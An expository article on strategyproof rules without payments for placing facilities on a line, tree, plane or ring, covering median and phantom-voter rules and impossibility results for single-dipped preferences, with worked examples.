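# Strategyproof rules without payments when agents want different kinds of things

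## Truthful reporting without money: the problem and the basic ideas

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for joint decisions when the participants hold relevant information privately and can misstate it. In mechanism design without money, the rule may choose an outcome but may not charge or pay anyone. The standard example is a town that must place one public facility on a street. The planner does not know what the residents want and has to ask them. A resident who understands how the answers determine the site may be able to get a site she prefers by answering falsely.

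Residents can also want different kinds of things. Most people would like a school nearby and a prison far away, but they disagree about some other facilities. Alcalde–Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz (2023), in *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*, give the examples of dog parks, football stadiums and dance clubs, which some residents want close and others want far away. The problem is to find out when a rule can make truthful reporting the best choice for every resident despite this disagreement.

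### A street, some residents and a rule

Let the street run from 0 to 100. The residents are the *agents*, and an agent's *report* is what she tells the planner, for instance "my ideal site is 30". A *rule*, which computer scientists call a mechanism, is a function that turns the agents' reports into one outcome, such as "build at the average of the reported sites". In the basic model of Procaccia and Tennenholtz's *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money*, agent $i$ has a location $x_i$, the rule $f$ maps the list of reported locations to a site $y$, and the agent's cost is the distance $|y - x_i|$. The street can also represent other scales. Procaccia and Tennenholtz use it for income tax rates from 0 to 50 per cent, and *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*, by Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), mentions the temperature of a classroom.

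An agent has a *single-peaked* preference if there is one best point on the line and moving away from it on either side makes things worse. A parent with her peak at 30 prefers a school at 40 to one at 50, and one at 20 to one at 10. A *single-dipped* preference has one worst point, and moving away from it on either side makes things better. A resident with her dip at 30 would rather have the prison at 50 than at 40. Both definitions compare only points on the same side of the peak or dip, so distance doesn't settle comparisons between points on opposite sides. One parent with her peak at 30 may prefer 20 to 45, while another with the same peak prefers 45 to 20. An agent's *preference type* is whether her preference is single-peaked or single-dipped.

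Suppose three residents have peaks at 30, 40 and 50, and a planner builds at the average of the reports. Honest reports put the facility at 40. If the first resident reports 0 instead, the average falls to 30, her ideal point. Similarly, if the other two are honest, the third resident can move the facility to 50, her ideal point, by reporting 80. If both exaggerate as far as the street allows, the reports are 0, 40 and 100, and the facility lands at about 46.7, which depends more on where the street ends than on where the residents live. Building at the midpoint of the two outermost reports keeps the longest walk as short as possible when reports are honest, but residents can manipulate this rule too. Chan and colleagues point out that the leftmost agent can pull the midpoint towards herself by reporting a place further left. In this example, she could move the facility to 30 by reporting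 10.

A rule is *strategyproof* if no agent can ever get an outcome she prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the distance model this means that for every list of locations, every agent $i$ and every false report $x_i'$,

$$|f(x_i, x_{-i}) - x_i| \le |f(x_i', x_{-i}) - x_i|,$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for the reports of everyone else. A rule that builds at 50 no matter what anyone reports is strategyproof, though useless. A better example is the rule that builds at the smallest report. The phrase "whatever the others report" makes the requirement demanding, and it is also what makes it attractive, because an honest agent then has no need to guess what her neighbours will do. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, objects to strategic voting on just this ground: it depends closely on the votes of others, and the interaction of many strategic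 voters is complex.

A rule is *group strategyproof* if no group can misreport together so that every member gets an outcome she prefers. Under the smallest-report rule, the facility in the example goes to 30. The residents at 40 and 50 would both like it further right, but only the resident at 30 could move it there, and she already has her ideal. A stricter version also rules out joint lies that help one member and leave the rest no worse off. Suppose the facility can go only to 20 or 40, the resident at 30 decides alone, and ties go to 20. A friend at 50 could ask her to report 31 instead. The friend would gain and she would lose nothing, so the rule meets the ordinary version but not the stricter one. Procaccia and Tennenholtz defend the ordinary version by arguing that, without side payments, an agent who does not strictly gain has no reason to join the scheme.

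The *range* of a rule is the set of outcomes that it selects for at least one set of reports. For example, a majority vote between the two ends of the street has the range {0, 100}. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no other feasible outcome is preferable for every agent. With peaks at 30, 40 and 50, a school at 60 is not Pareto efficient, since all three parents would rather have it at 50. A rule is *dictatorial* if it always picks one fixed agent's favourite outcome in the range, such as the second resident's peak. Such a rule is strategyproof because the dictator gets the outcome she reports as her favourite, and no other agent's report affects the outcome. The *domain* is the set of preferences that the agents may have. For a school, the planner might assume that the domain is all single-peaked preferences.

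By the revelation principle, a procedure with several rounds of questions can achieve nothing that asking agents directly for their preferences cannot. If a procedure gives every agent a strategy that is best whatever the others do, the planner can instead collect the agents' preferences and play those strategies on their behalf. The outcome is the same, and reporting honestly is now each agent's best strategy. Several rounds may still save effort, as Nisan notes, but we only need to consider direct reports to find out what is achievable.

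### What payments would do

If money could change hands, the averaging rule would be easy to repair. The general method is named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. In the version Nisan calls the Clarke pivot rule, each agent pays for the loss her participation causes the others. Suppose that each resident's loss, in cents, is the square of her distance from the facility, so that the average is the site with the smallest total loss. Without the first resident, the planner would build at 45, and the residents at 40 and 50 would lose 25 cents each, for a total of 50. Her honest report moves the facility to 40, where they lose 0 and 100. She therefore pays 50 cents and loses another 100 from her own distance, for a total of 150. If she reports 0, the lie that helped her under plain averaging, the facility moves to her location, but the others lose 100 and 400 and she pays 450, three times her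 total loss from reporting honestly.

This happens because her own loss plus her payment always equals the total loss of all three residents minus 50, and the 50 depends only on the others' reports. She is therefore best off when the total loss is smallest, which is also what the planner wants. *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* (2009) points out that with such payments a planner could always build a facility at the optimal site and still get honest reports.

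The method assumes that money measures every agent's gains and losses on a common scale, and the payments it collects may not match the amount needed. For example, if a bridge costs 100 and three citizens value it at 40, 35 and 45, each citizen is decisive because the other two values total less than 100. Under the Clarke rule they pay 20, 15 and 25, which leaves 40 of the cost uncovered. Nisan shows that such a shortfall is unavoidable in general.

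More often, payments are ruled out entirely. Procaccia and Tennenholtz, citing Schummer and Vohra's *Mechanism Design without Money* (2007), note that payments may be unethical, as in political decisions, or illegal, as in organ donation. They add that payments over the internet raise security and banking problems. Nguyễn, Perotin and Simon (2026), in *Strategic Facility Location in Euclidean Spaces*, name medicine and public services as settings where transfers are not an appropriate incentive. Charging residents for influence over the site of a clinic would also favor the rich. Without payments, only the choice of outcome can reward honesty. The planner cannot compensate the resident at 30 for a site at 40, or charge her if her false report moves it to 30, so the rule itself must ensure that she gains nothing by misreporting.

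### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and two ways round it

Without payments, a rule can do very little to encourage truthful reporting if the agents may have any preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that, when the domain contains every possible ranking of the outcomes, a strategyproof rule with more than two outcomes in its range is dictatorial. The theorem covers every rule that picks a single outcome without a lottery. Plurality voting, for example, is not strategyproof. Nine residents vote on sites A, B and C, with ties going to A. Four put A first, four put B first, and the last puts C first and B second. If the last resident votes honestly for C, A and B tie and A wins. If she votes for B, B wins, and she gets her second choice instead of her last.

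One way around the theorem is to let the rule choose between only two outcomes. Majority voting between two sites is strategyproof because a resident's vote either makes no difference or moves the result to the site she votes for. But the planner has to discard every other site in advance. If the vote is between 0 and 100 and every resident wants the facility at 50, the rule cannot choose 50. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues observe that rules with a range of two are not Pareto efficient on the domain of all preferences, and that the literature has therefore concentrated on restricting the domain instead.

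A smaller domain makes strategyproofness easier to satisfy because it contains fewer true preferences and fewer possible lies. With two agents and three sites in a row (left, middle and right), each agent has six possible strict rankings. Strategyproofness requires that neither agent can gain by reporting a false ranking, whatever the other reports. There are 30 pairs of a true ranking and a false one, for each of two agents and each of the six reports the other might make, so a rule must pass 360 comparisons. Only four of the six rankings are single-peaked, because the other two put the middle site last. If the planner can be sure that both agents have single-peaked preferences, only 96 comparisons remain. Any rule that passes all 360 also passes these 96, so shrinking the domain never eliminates a strategyproof rule. It may add some, because a rule that fails only among the other 264 now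 qualifies. The median rules for single-peaked preferences are the best-known example of rules gained this way.

Restricting preferences does not always make better rules possible. Barberà and Peleg showed that even if preferences must be continuous, so that nearby sites are about equally good, every strategyproof rule with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial. Procaccia and Tennenholtz count this result among the important variations on the theorem. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) reports that some researchers look for domains narrow enough to allow good rules, others prove impossibility on ever smaller domains, and recent work gives exact conditions for when good rules exist. A restriction also has to match people's actual preferences. The planner cannot make residents' preferences single-peaked by designing a form that accepts only single-peaked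 reports.

### Testing a rule by the outcomes an agent can reach

Checking comparisons one at a time is impractical for a whole street. A better way is to hold everyone else's reports fixed, list the outcomes the remaining agent could bring about by varying her own report, and check whether the truth always gets her the best outcome on that list. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms*, call the list her menu and credit Peter Hammond (1979) with the theorem that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it passes this test. Barberà, in *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives*, calls the same list her options and offers the test as an alternative definition of strategyproofness.

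This is true because every lie leads to some outcome on the list, so if telling the truth already gets her the best one, no lie can improve on it. If telling the truth gets her anything less, she gains by submitting whichever report produces the best outcome.

Under the averaging rule, with the other two reports at 40 and 50, the first resident can put the facility anywhere from 30 to about 63.3 by reporting anything from 0 to 100. Her peak is 30, which she could reach by reporting 0, but an honest report puts the facility at 40, so the rule fails this test. Under the smallest-report rule, she can reach only the points from 0 to 40. An honest report puts the facility at 30 if her peak is 30 and at 40 if her peak is 60, which is the best she can reach in each case. The rule passes for single-peaked preferences.

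It fails as soon as a resident wants the facility far away. If her home and her dip are both at 30 and she cares only about distance, her favourite site is 100. But an honest report of 100 leaves the facility at 40, only ten units from her house. By changing her report, she can move the facility to any point from 0 to 40. The best of these for her is 0, which she gets by pretending that 0 is her ideal.

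Under a dictatorship, the dictator can reach every outcome in the rule's range, while everyone else can reach only one. In a majority vote between two sites, a voter can reach both if the others are tied and only one if they are not. When agents are located in a plane or a higher-dimensional space and care about straight-line distance, a strategyproof rule must give each agent who reports honestly a nearest point of the set she can reach. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) uses this fact.

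The test also suggests a way to explain strategyproof procedures to participants. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, note that participants in these procedures often misreport anyway, possibly because they do not see that honesty is safe. The paper proposes describing the procedure to each person as a choice from a menu that her own report cannot change. Serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose in a fixed order from whatever is left, already has this form, and almost anyone can see without a proof that she should take the place she likes best.

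### What the planner may know

The lies an agent can tell depend on the domain, and therefore on what the planner knows beforehand. When some agents want a facility nearby and others want it far away, it matters whether the planner knows each agent's preference type and the location of her peak or dip. Chan and colleagues classify models of such facilities by whether the preference types, the locations, or both are private.

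A resident who dislikes dogs lives at location 30 in a town that is about to build a dog park. If the planner knows her address but not her attitude, she can pose as a dog lover but cannot claim to live at 80. If the planner instead knows from a register who owns a dog, and assumes that owners want the park near and everyone else wants it far, she can lie about where her dip (her least preferred location) is, but not about having one. If the planner knows neither, she can lie about either or both. Even a planner who knows both can't tell whether she would rather have the park at 10 or at 45, unless preferences depend only on distance, as some models assume. In the model of Alcalde–Unzu and colleagues, the planner knows whether each agent has a peak or a dip, but not its location or the rest of the agent's preference.

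## A school that everyone wants nearby

If every resident has a single-peaked preference, the planner can build at the median of the reported peaks. With peaks at 30, 40 and 50, the median is 40. It stays at 40 if the resident at 30 reports 0 or the resident at 50 reports 80, the two lies that helped them when the planner took the average.

Duncan Black studied this rule in 1948 as part of a theory of majority voting. With an odd number of residents, the median peak beats every other site in a vote between the two. If the other site is further right, for example, the resident with the median peak and everyone to her left vote for the median, and together they make up more than half. A site that beats every other site in this way is a *Condorcet winner*. Weymark (2011) recounts in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* that Black also showed that the rule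 is strategyproof, and let one resident break ties when the number of residents is even. The median also minimises the residents' total distance from the facility, as Cheng and Zhou (2015) note in *A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games*.

### Why a lie cannot help

Suppose the number of residents is odd and the reports of all but one are fixed. The middle two fixed reports are $l$ and $h$, with $l \le h$. If the remaining resident reports $r$, the overall median is $r$ when $r$ lies between $l$ and $h$, $l$ when $r$ is below $l$, and $h$ when $r$ is above $h$. Her menu is therefore the interval from $l$ to $h$.

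If her peak $p$ lies in this interval, an honest report puts the facility at $p$. If $p$ is smaller than $l$, every point she can reach lies to the right of her peak, so the best of them is $l$, and an honest report gives her $l$. If $p$ is larger than $h$, she likewise gets $h$, the best she can reach. In every case the honest outcome is

$$\operatorname{med}(l, p, h) = \min\{h, \max\{l, p\}\},$$

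which is her favourite point on the menu. The median therefore passes the menu test.

The proof never uses a comparison between two points on opposite sides of a peak, so it holds for all single-peaked preferences, not only those based on distance.

Groups cannot gain either. Suppose some residents misreport together and the median moves to the right of $m$. This can happen only if someone whose peak is at $m$ or to its left reports a point to the right of $m$. The move makes her worse off, so she had no reason to join. The same argument covers moves to the left, so the median is group strategyproof.

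### Phantom voters

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all the other rules that work in this way. Call a rule *anonymous* if the outcome depends only on the reports and not on who submitted which. If a rule sees only the residents' peaks, it is anonymous and strategyproof exactly when there are $n+1$ fixed numbers $a_0, \dots, a_n$ such that

$$f(p_1, \dots, p_n) = \operatorname{med}(p_1, \dots, p_n, a_0, \dots, a_n).$$

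The planner chooses the fixed numbers before anyone reports, and may set some of them to minus or plus infinity. They are called *phantoms* because they count as if extra voters had submitted them. The reports and phantoms together make $2n+1$ numbers, which is odd, so there is always a single median.

Two residents have peaks at 3 and 8, and the phantoms are at minus infinity, 5 and plus infinity. In order, the five numbers are $-\infty, 3, 5, 8, +\infty$, so the facility goes to the median, 5. By changing her report, the resident at 3 can move the facility only to points from 5 to 8, and the resident at 8 can move it only to points from 3 to 5, so neither can do better than 5. If the peaks were 6 and 8, the facility would go to 6. The planner leaves the default of 5 only when both peaks are on the same side of it, and then moves only as far as the nearer peak.

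Many familiar rules are phantom medians. For three residents with peaks at 20, 50 and 90:

| Rule | Phantoms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest peak | $-\infty, -\infty, -\infty, +\infty$ | 20 |
| Median peak | $-\infty, -\infty, +\infty, +\infty$ | 50 |
| Largest peak | $-\infty, +\infty, +\infty, +\infty$ | 90 |
| Always 35 | $35, 35, 35, 35$ | 35 |
| 60, unless all three want it on the same side of 60 | $-\infty, 60, 60, +\infty$ | 60 |

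With $n$ residents, the minimum needs $n$ phantoms at minus infinity and one at plus infinity, and the maximum needs the reverse. A constant rule puts all $n+1$ phantoms on one point, where they outnumber the residents.

Phantoms can make the facility's location match the average in some cases. Suppose three residents live on a street from 0 to 100, and the phantoms are at 0, 33⅓, 66⅔ and 100. If two residents report 0 and one reports 100, the facility goes to 33⅓, which is the average. It also goes to the average whenever all the peaks are at the ends of the street. Rules for dividing a budget build on this idea by moving the phantoms until the shares add up to the whole budget.

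A constant rule is not Pareto efficient, because it puts the school at 35 even if all the peaks are at 80. Moulin showed that the anonymous, strategyproof and Pareto efficient rules need only $n-1$ phantoms. This amounts to placing one of the $n+1$ phantoms at minus infinity and another at plus infinity, where they cancel out. The outcome then always lies between the smallest and the largest peak.

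We can see why there are no other rules by taking any anonymous, strategyproof rule on the street from 0 to 100 that uses only peaks, and fixing everyone's report but one. The remaining resident's menu cannot have a gap. If she could reach 40 and 70 but nothing between them, and her peak were at 50, she might prefer either 40 or 70. Her honest report is 50 in both cases and leads to the same outcome, so in one of them she would gain by lying. Weymark uses this argument for the range of a rule, and it also works for a menu.

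Her menu is therefore an interval. Its left end is what she gets by reporting 0, its right end is what she gets by reporting 100, and for any other peak she gets the median of her peak and these two ends. Applying this to one resident after another shows that the outcome for any set of peaks follows from the outcomes when every resident reports either 0 or 100. Because the rule is anonymous, those outcomes depend only on how many residents report 100. Let $a_k$ be the outcome when $k$ of them do. These $n+1$ numbers determine the whole rule.

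The same numbers can serve as phantoms. When $k$ residents report 100 and the other $n-k$ report 0, the median of the $2n+1$ reports and phantoms is $a_k$, so the phantom median agrees with the original rule in all the extreme cases. It is also strategyproof, by the proof already given for the ordinary median, so the two rules agree everywhere.

### Must the rule see only peaks?

Moulin assumed that each resident reports only her peak, which leaves out some strategyproof rules. In a majority vote between sites at 0 and 100, a resident whose peak is at 50 could prefer either one, so she has to tell the planner which. Weymark proves that when all single-peaked preferences are possible, a strategyproof rule depends on peaks alone exactly when its range has no gaps. A planner who is willing to build anywhere on the street therefore loses nothing by asking only for peaks. This includes every planner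 who insists on Pareto efficiency, since an efficient rule must build at the residents' peak whenever they all share one.

Barberà and Jackson (1994), in *A characterization of strategy-proof social choice functions for economies with pure public goods*, dropped Moulin's assumption and described all strategyproof rules, including those whose range has gaps. If a resident has a single favourite among the sites that the rule might select, the rule can use only that favourite from the resident's preferences. A resident whose peak falls in a gap may be indifferent between the sites on either side of it, so the rule must also specify how to handle such ties.

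Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, replaced the assumption with unanimity, which looks weaker and requires only that the facility go to the residents' peak when they all share one. They also restricted residents to *quadratic* preferences, the literature's term for preferences that depend only on distance from the facility. On a continuous line, every strategyproof rule that respects unanimity is still a generalised median rule, meaning a phantom median or its version with unequal power, even though the smaller domain could have allowed new rules.

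The key step in their proof is showing that such a rule must be *uncompromising*. If a resident's peak lies to the right of the outcome, she can change her report to any other point on that side without moving the facility, so exaggerating has no effect. The outcome also cannot vary smoothly with the reports. As a resident slides her report along the street, the facility stands still, then moves with the report, then stands still again. Border and Jordan show that the only uncompromising rules without such kinks are dictatorial or constant, which also excludes the average and every smooth variation on it.

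Their result requires unanimity. A rule that builds at −1 if no peak is above 0, and at +1 otherwise, is strategyproof if residents care only about distance, because everyone with a peak above 0 prefers +1 and nobody else does. But if all peaks are at 0, the rule builds at −1, so it is not unanimous, and any resident can move the facility to +1 by reporting a positive peak, so it is not uncompromising either. It also stops being strategyproof once the domain includes all single-peaked preferences, since a resident with her peak at 0 may then prefer +1 and report a positive peak to get it.

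### Residents with unequal power

Without anonymity, the rule has to track which residents, not just how many, want the facility on each side of a point. Barberà describes these rules by giving each possible site a list of the coalitions strong enough to stop the outcome from lying to its right. The planner starts at the left end of the street and, at each site, finds the residents whose peaks are there or further left. The facility goes to the first site whose list contains that coalition.

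The lists must meet three conditions:

- If a coalition is on a site's list, so is every larger coalition that contains it.
- If a coalition is on a site's list, it is also on the list of every site further right.
- Every coalition with at least one member is on the list of the rightmost site.

If a larger coalition could be weaker than a smaller one, honesty would fail. Suppose that resident A alone can keep the facility at 25 or further left, but A and B together cannot. With A and B both at 0 and everyone else at 100, B would do better to report 100. The condition on sites further right is a matter of consistency, because an outcome that is not to the right of 25 is not to the right of 50 either. And no outcome can lie beyond the end of the street. (To include constant rules, the planner can also put the empty coalition on a list, which keeps the outcome from ever lying to the right of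 that site.)

For example, let the sites be 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, with three residents, A, B and C, and these lists:

| Site | Coalitions that can stop the outcome lying further right |
|---|---|
| 0 and 25 | AB, AC, ABC |
| 50 and 75 | A, AB, AC, BC, ABC |
| 100 | every coalition |

Suppose A's peak is at 0, B's at 75 and C's at 100. At 0 and 25 the planner finds only A, and A alone is not on the list for either point. A alone is on the list for 50, so the facility goes there. If A and B swap peaks, the planner finds only B at 50, and B alone is not on that list. The facility then goes to 75, where the planner finds both A and B. So A can pull the facility to 50 without help, but B cannot. To pull it further left, A needs one of the others.

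Nobody can gain by lying. With B at 0, C at 25 and A at 100, the outcome is 50, because B and C together are on the list at 50 but not at 25. B and C would each like the facility further left, but their honest reports already count them both at 25. A would like it further right, but she is already missing from every coalition to the left of 100. In general, residents vote under this rule at each site on whether to go further right. A resident who reports honestly votes the way she wants at every site, and the first condition ensures that her vote never works against her.

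When only the size of a coalition matters, the lists reduce to phantoms. The outcome is at or to the left of a point $x$ when at least $n+1$ of the $2n+1$ numbers are, so each phantom at or to the left of $x$ means one fewer resident is needed. In the example with phantoms at minus infinity, 5 and plus infinity, both residents must agree to build to the left of 5, but either can prevent building to the right of 5.

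Moulin's own version without anonymity uses a fixed number $a_S$ for every coalition $S$, which is the leftmost site whose list contains $S$. The outcome is

$$f(p_1, \dots, p_n) = \min_{S} \max\big(\{p_i : i \in S\} \cup \{a_S\}\big).$$

In the table, $a_A = 50$, $a_{AB} = 0$ and $a_B = 100$. There are $2^n$ such numbers, compared with $n+1$ phantoms in the anonymous case. A committee of ten needs 1,024 numbers instead of 11, so it is often easier to state a rule using lists or weighted votes. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) gives simple representations that link the phantoms to the coalitions.

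A consortium of oil companies adopted a weighted rule of this kind in 1954 to set Iran's annual output. As Border and Jordan describe it, each company voted for a level, with a weight equal to its fixed share of the output. The consortium chose the highest level such that companies with at least 70 per cent of the shares had voted for that much or more. If three companies with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent vote for 100, 80 and 60 units, they produce 80, because companies with 80 per cent of the shares voted for at least 80 units and only the company with 50 per cent voted for more.

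### Branching roads

Generalised medians still work in a town with more than one street if the roads form a *tree*, a network without loops. Suppose three roads meet at a junction, with one resident at the far end of each. On the route from the first resident to the second, the third counts as living at the junction, because that is the nearest point to her on the route. The median on this route is therefore the junction. The same is true of the other two routes, so the facility goes at the junction.

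Schummer and Vohra (2001), in *Strategy-proof Location on a Network*, show that every strategyproof rule whose range is the whole tree applies a generalised median rule to each route between two ends of the network, and selects the one point chosen on every route that passes through it. The rules for different routes must agree wherever the routes share a stretch of road. Otherwise, when one coalition is at one end of a shared stretch and everyone else is at the other, the rule for one route could favour the coalition while the rule for another favoured its opponents, giving the planner two answers to the same reports. Schummer and Vohra assume that residents care only about distance along the roads, but their characterisation also holds for all single-peaked preferences on the tree.

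Filimonov and Meir (2021), in *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms on Discrete Trees*, express the result in terms of how the facility moves. When one resident changes her report, the facility either stays put or moves toward her new report along part of the route from her old one. A rule that can place the facility at any point of a continuous tree is strategyproof exactly when it has this property.

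### Sites in a plane

If the facility can go anywhere in a plane, the planner can take the median on each axis separately. With residents at (10, 20), (40, 90) and (70, 30), the median is 40 from west to east and 30 from south to north, so the facility goes to (40, 30). This rule is strategyproof if preferences are *separable*, meaning that a resident's ranking of positions on one axis does not depend on the position on the other. Border and Jordan prove that on this domain every strategyproof rule that respects unanimity splits into one generalised median rule for each axis. If the domain contains only preferences based on straight-line distance, other such rules exist, including some that do not split up along any choice of axes.

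Deciding the two coordinates separately can put the school farther from every resident than necessary, a problem that does not arise on a line. Suppose one resident lives at (0, 0) and decides the west–east position, while another lives at (6, 8) and decides the south–north position. The school goes to (0, 8), which is 8 units from the first resident and 6 from the second. At (3, 4), it would be 5 units from each.

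Separability is also fragile. Border and Jordan show that if preferences may depart from it even slightly, only dictatorial rules are both strategyproof and unanimous. To illustrate their idea, suppose again that the first resident controls the west–east position and the second controls the height. The first resident's ideal site is (0, 0), but the further north the facility is, the further west she wants it, so at height $y$ her favourite west–east position is $-y/2$. The rule must give her that position, or she would have a reason to lie. The second resident wants (10, 10) and cares only about straight-line distance. If he reports honestly, the facility goes to (−5, 10), 15 units away from him. If he asks for a height of 4, it goes to (−2, 4), about 13.4 units away. He can gain by lying because the height he reports now also affects the west–east position.

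The two medians may also land on a spot where nobody can build, such as a lake. *Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges* (Barberà, Massó and Serizawa, 1998) extends the result to irregularly shaped regions. The rules are still generalised medians on each axis, but their coalition lists must fit together so that the combined choice is always feasible.

### Ring roads

The result changes if the network contains a loop. Schummer and Vohra give the example of choosing a meeting time, where the hours of the day form a circle. Suppose three people's ideal times are midnight, 9:00 and 19:00. On a line the median minimises total distance, so a natural substitute is the time with the smallest total distance around the clock. The total is 14 hours for midnight, 15 for 19:00 and 19 for 9:00, and no other time has a smaller total than midnight, so the meeting is at midnight. That is five hours from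 the ideal of the person who prefers 19:00. If she reports 17:00 instead, the totals become 16 for midnight, 17 for 9:00 and 15 for 17:00, and the meeting moves to 17:00, two hours from her ideal.

No other rule avoids the problem. Schummer and Vohra prove that a strategyproof rule that can select every point on a ring must be dictatorial, even if residents care only about distance. A short arc of the ring is no different from a line, so the rule must act as a generalised median there. Suppose that on a clock face, one coalition reports 2 o'clock, everyone else reports 1 o'clock, and the outcome is half past one. The coalition must then win outright when it reports 1 o'clock and the others report half past twelve, since it could have pulled the outcome past 1 o'clock. Repeating this argument on each earlier arc, all the way round the clock, shows that the coalition also wins outright between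 1 and 2, which contradicts the outcome of half past one. A coalition must therefore win outright on every short arc or on none, so there can be no phantoms between the residents' peaks, and the outcome is always somebody's peak.

Suppose three residents are spaced evenly around the ring and the rule selects the first one's peak. If her peak moves a little towards the third resident's, she could still get her old peak by reporting it. Strategyproofness therefore requires an outcome at least as close to her new peak, and the only peak that close is the new one itself. Repeating this step, she can move right up to the third resident and still win. She also wins if the second resident joins the third, so those two cannot outvote her. The same argument works in the other direction, so she is a dictator. For larger groups, Schummer and Vohra treat two residents as one and argue by induction.

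On a network with a loop, a strategyproof rule need not give one resident full control everywhere. Suppose a straight road leads off a ring. If at least one peak is on the ring, the rule places the school at the point on the ring closest to the first resident's peak. If all the peaks are on the road, it places the school at the peak closest to the ring. This rule is strategyproof, and it gives the first resident full control on the ring but not on the road. In a city with ring roads in the centre and branching roads in the suburbs, such a resident could choose any spot in the centre, or choose a suburb and leave the exact site partly to the others.

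### Separate sites

These results assume that the facility can stand at any point along a road. If it can stand only at certain stops, a ring is not always a problem. *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part II* (Nehring and Puppe, 2005) studies finite sets of sites where residents prefer one site to another whenever the first lies between the second and their peak. The best case is a network in which any three sites have a median, a site that lies between each pair of them. Lines and trees qualify, and so does a ring of four sites. Its sites are like the corners of a square, so the planner can hold one majority vote on east or west and another on north or south. But a ring of six sites on its own allows only dictatorial rules, and no network with a ring of odd length has an anonymous strategyproof rule.

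On a discrete tree, where the school can only go at separate stops, more rules are strategyproof if residents care only about distance (quadratic preferences) than if they can have any single-peaked preferences. Filimonov and Meir give an example with five sites. Site C is next to A, B and D, and site E lies beyond D. One resident is at A and the other at D, and the rule places the school at B. If the resident at D reports E instead, the rule places it at A. Both A and B are two steps from D, so she gains nothing if she cares only about distance. But a single-peaked preference can rank A above B, in which case she gains by lying.

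The same gap between the two domains appears on a line of separate stops, but not on a continuous line. Filimonov and Meir report a result of Dokow and colleagues that, on a ring of separate stops, strategyproof rules under quadratic preferences are only "almost dictatorial". A planner who wants to use these extra rules has to be confident that residents are indifferent between sites at equal distances.

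### When the planner may be wrong about the residents

All the rules in this section rely on every resident wanting the school nearby. Arribillaga and Massó (2014), in *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability*, ask which of these rules is least manipulable if some residents have other preferences. They call one rule at least as manipulable as another if every preference that gives a resident an opportunity to gain by lying under the other rule also gives her one under this rule. For anonymous rules that are not constant, the comparison depends only on the phantoms, listed in order. One rule is at least as manipulable as another exactly when the interval between its outermost phantoms contains the other rule's corresponding interval, and the same holds for the interval between the second and second-to-last phantoms.

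With three residents on a street from 0 to 100, the ordinary median has phantoms at 0, 0, 100 and 100. A second rule has phantoms at 0, 40, 60 and 100. A resident at 20 wants the school as far away as possible, so her favourite site is 100. If the others report 0 and 30, the ordinary median puts the school at 30 when she is honest, ten units from her home, but she can move it to 0, twenty units away, by reporting 0. Under the second rule, her honest report puts it at 40, also twenty units away, and no lie helps her, whatever the others report. However, the second rule can build the school away from where the majority wants it. If two residents' favourite site is 0 and the third's is 100, the second rule builds at 40, while the ordinary median builds at 0.

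## A prison that everyone wants far away

A resident with a single-dipped preference always has one of the two ends of the street as her favourite site. On a street from 0 to 100, a resident with her dip at 30 prefers 0 to every other site on the left of her dip and 100 to every other site on the right, so her favourite must be 0 or 100. Which one depends on how she compares sites on opposite sides of her dip.

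Rules that work for a school, such as the median, can fail when residents want the facility far away, and the menu test shows why. Suppose that, with everyone else's reports fixed, one resident could reach three sites. Some report of hers leads to the middle one. If that report is honest, she would prefer one of the two outer sites, and she can get it by lying. A resident's menu under a strategyproof rule therefore never contains more than two sites, whereas for a school it can be a whole stretch of the street.

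### At most two outcomes

If residents may have any single-dipped preference, every strategyproof rule has at most two outcomes in its range, even though a resident's menu may change when the others change their reports. Alcalde–Unzu and colleagues credit this theorem to Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2012) and to Manjunath's *Efficient and strategy-proof social choice when preferences are single-dipped* (2014).

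The proof is short for two residents and three sites, numbered 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. The ranking 1-2-3 puts site 1 first and site 3 last. The single-dipped rankings are 1-2-3, 1-3-2, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1, since the other two put site 2 first. Suppose a strategyproof rule has all three sites in its range.

We can assume that the rule is efficient within its range, meaning that it never selects a site when both residents prefer another site in the range. *Individual versus group strategy-proofness*, a 2010 paper also by Barberà, Berga and Moreno, shows that when all preferences are single-dipped, every strategyproof rule is also group strategyproof. If both residents preferred site 3 to the outcome, they could both gain by jointly submitting reports that lead to site 3, which group strategyproofness rules out.

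Because the rule is efficient, it can select site 2 in only one situation. If a resident ranks site 2 last, both residents prefer the other resident's favourite, which is site 1 or site 3, to site 2. If both report 1-2-3, they both prefer site 1, and if both report 3-2-1, they both prefer site 3. So one resident must report 1-2-3 and the other 3-2-1. Call them Ann and Bea, and suppose that the rule selects site 2 for these reports.

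Now let Ann report 1-3-2 while Bea still reports 3-2-1. The outcome can't be site 2, which Ann now ranks last. It can't be site 1 either, because if Ann's true ranking were 1-2-3, she could get site 1 instead of site 2 by reporting 1-3-2. So the outcome must be site 3. By the same reasoning, if Ann reports 1-2-3 and Bea reports 3-1-2, the outcome must be site 1.

| | Bea reports 3-2-1 | Bea reports 3-1-2 |
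|---|---|---|
| Ann reports 1-2-3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ann reports 1-3-2 | 3 | both 1 and 3 |

The bottom right cell is impossible to fill. If Ann's true ranking is 1-3-2 and Bea's is 3-1-2, Bea can get site 3, her favourite, by reporting 3-2-1, so the rule must also choose site 3 when she is honest. But Ann can get site 1, her favourite, by reporting 1-2-3, so the rule must choose site 1 when she is honest. It can't choose both, so no strategyproof rule has all three sites in its range.

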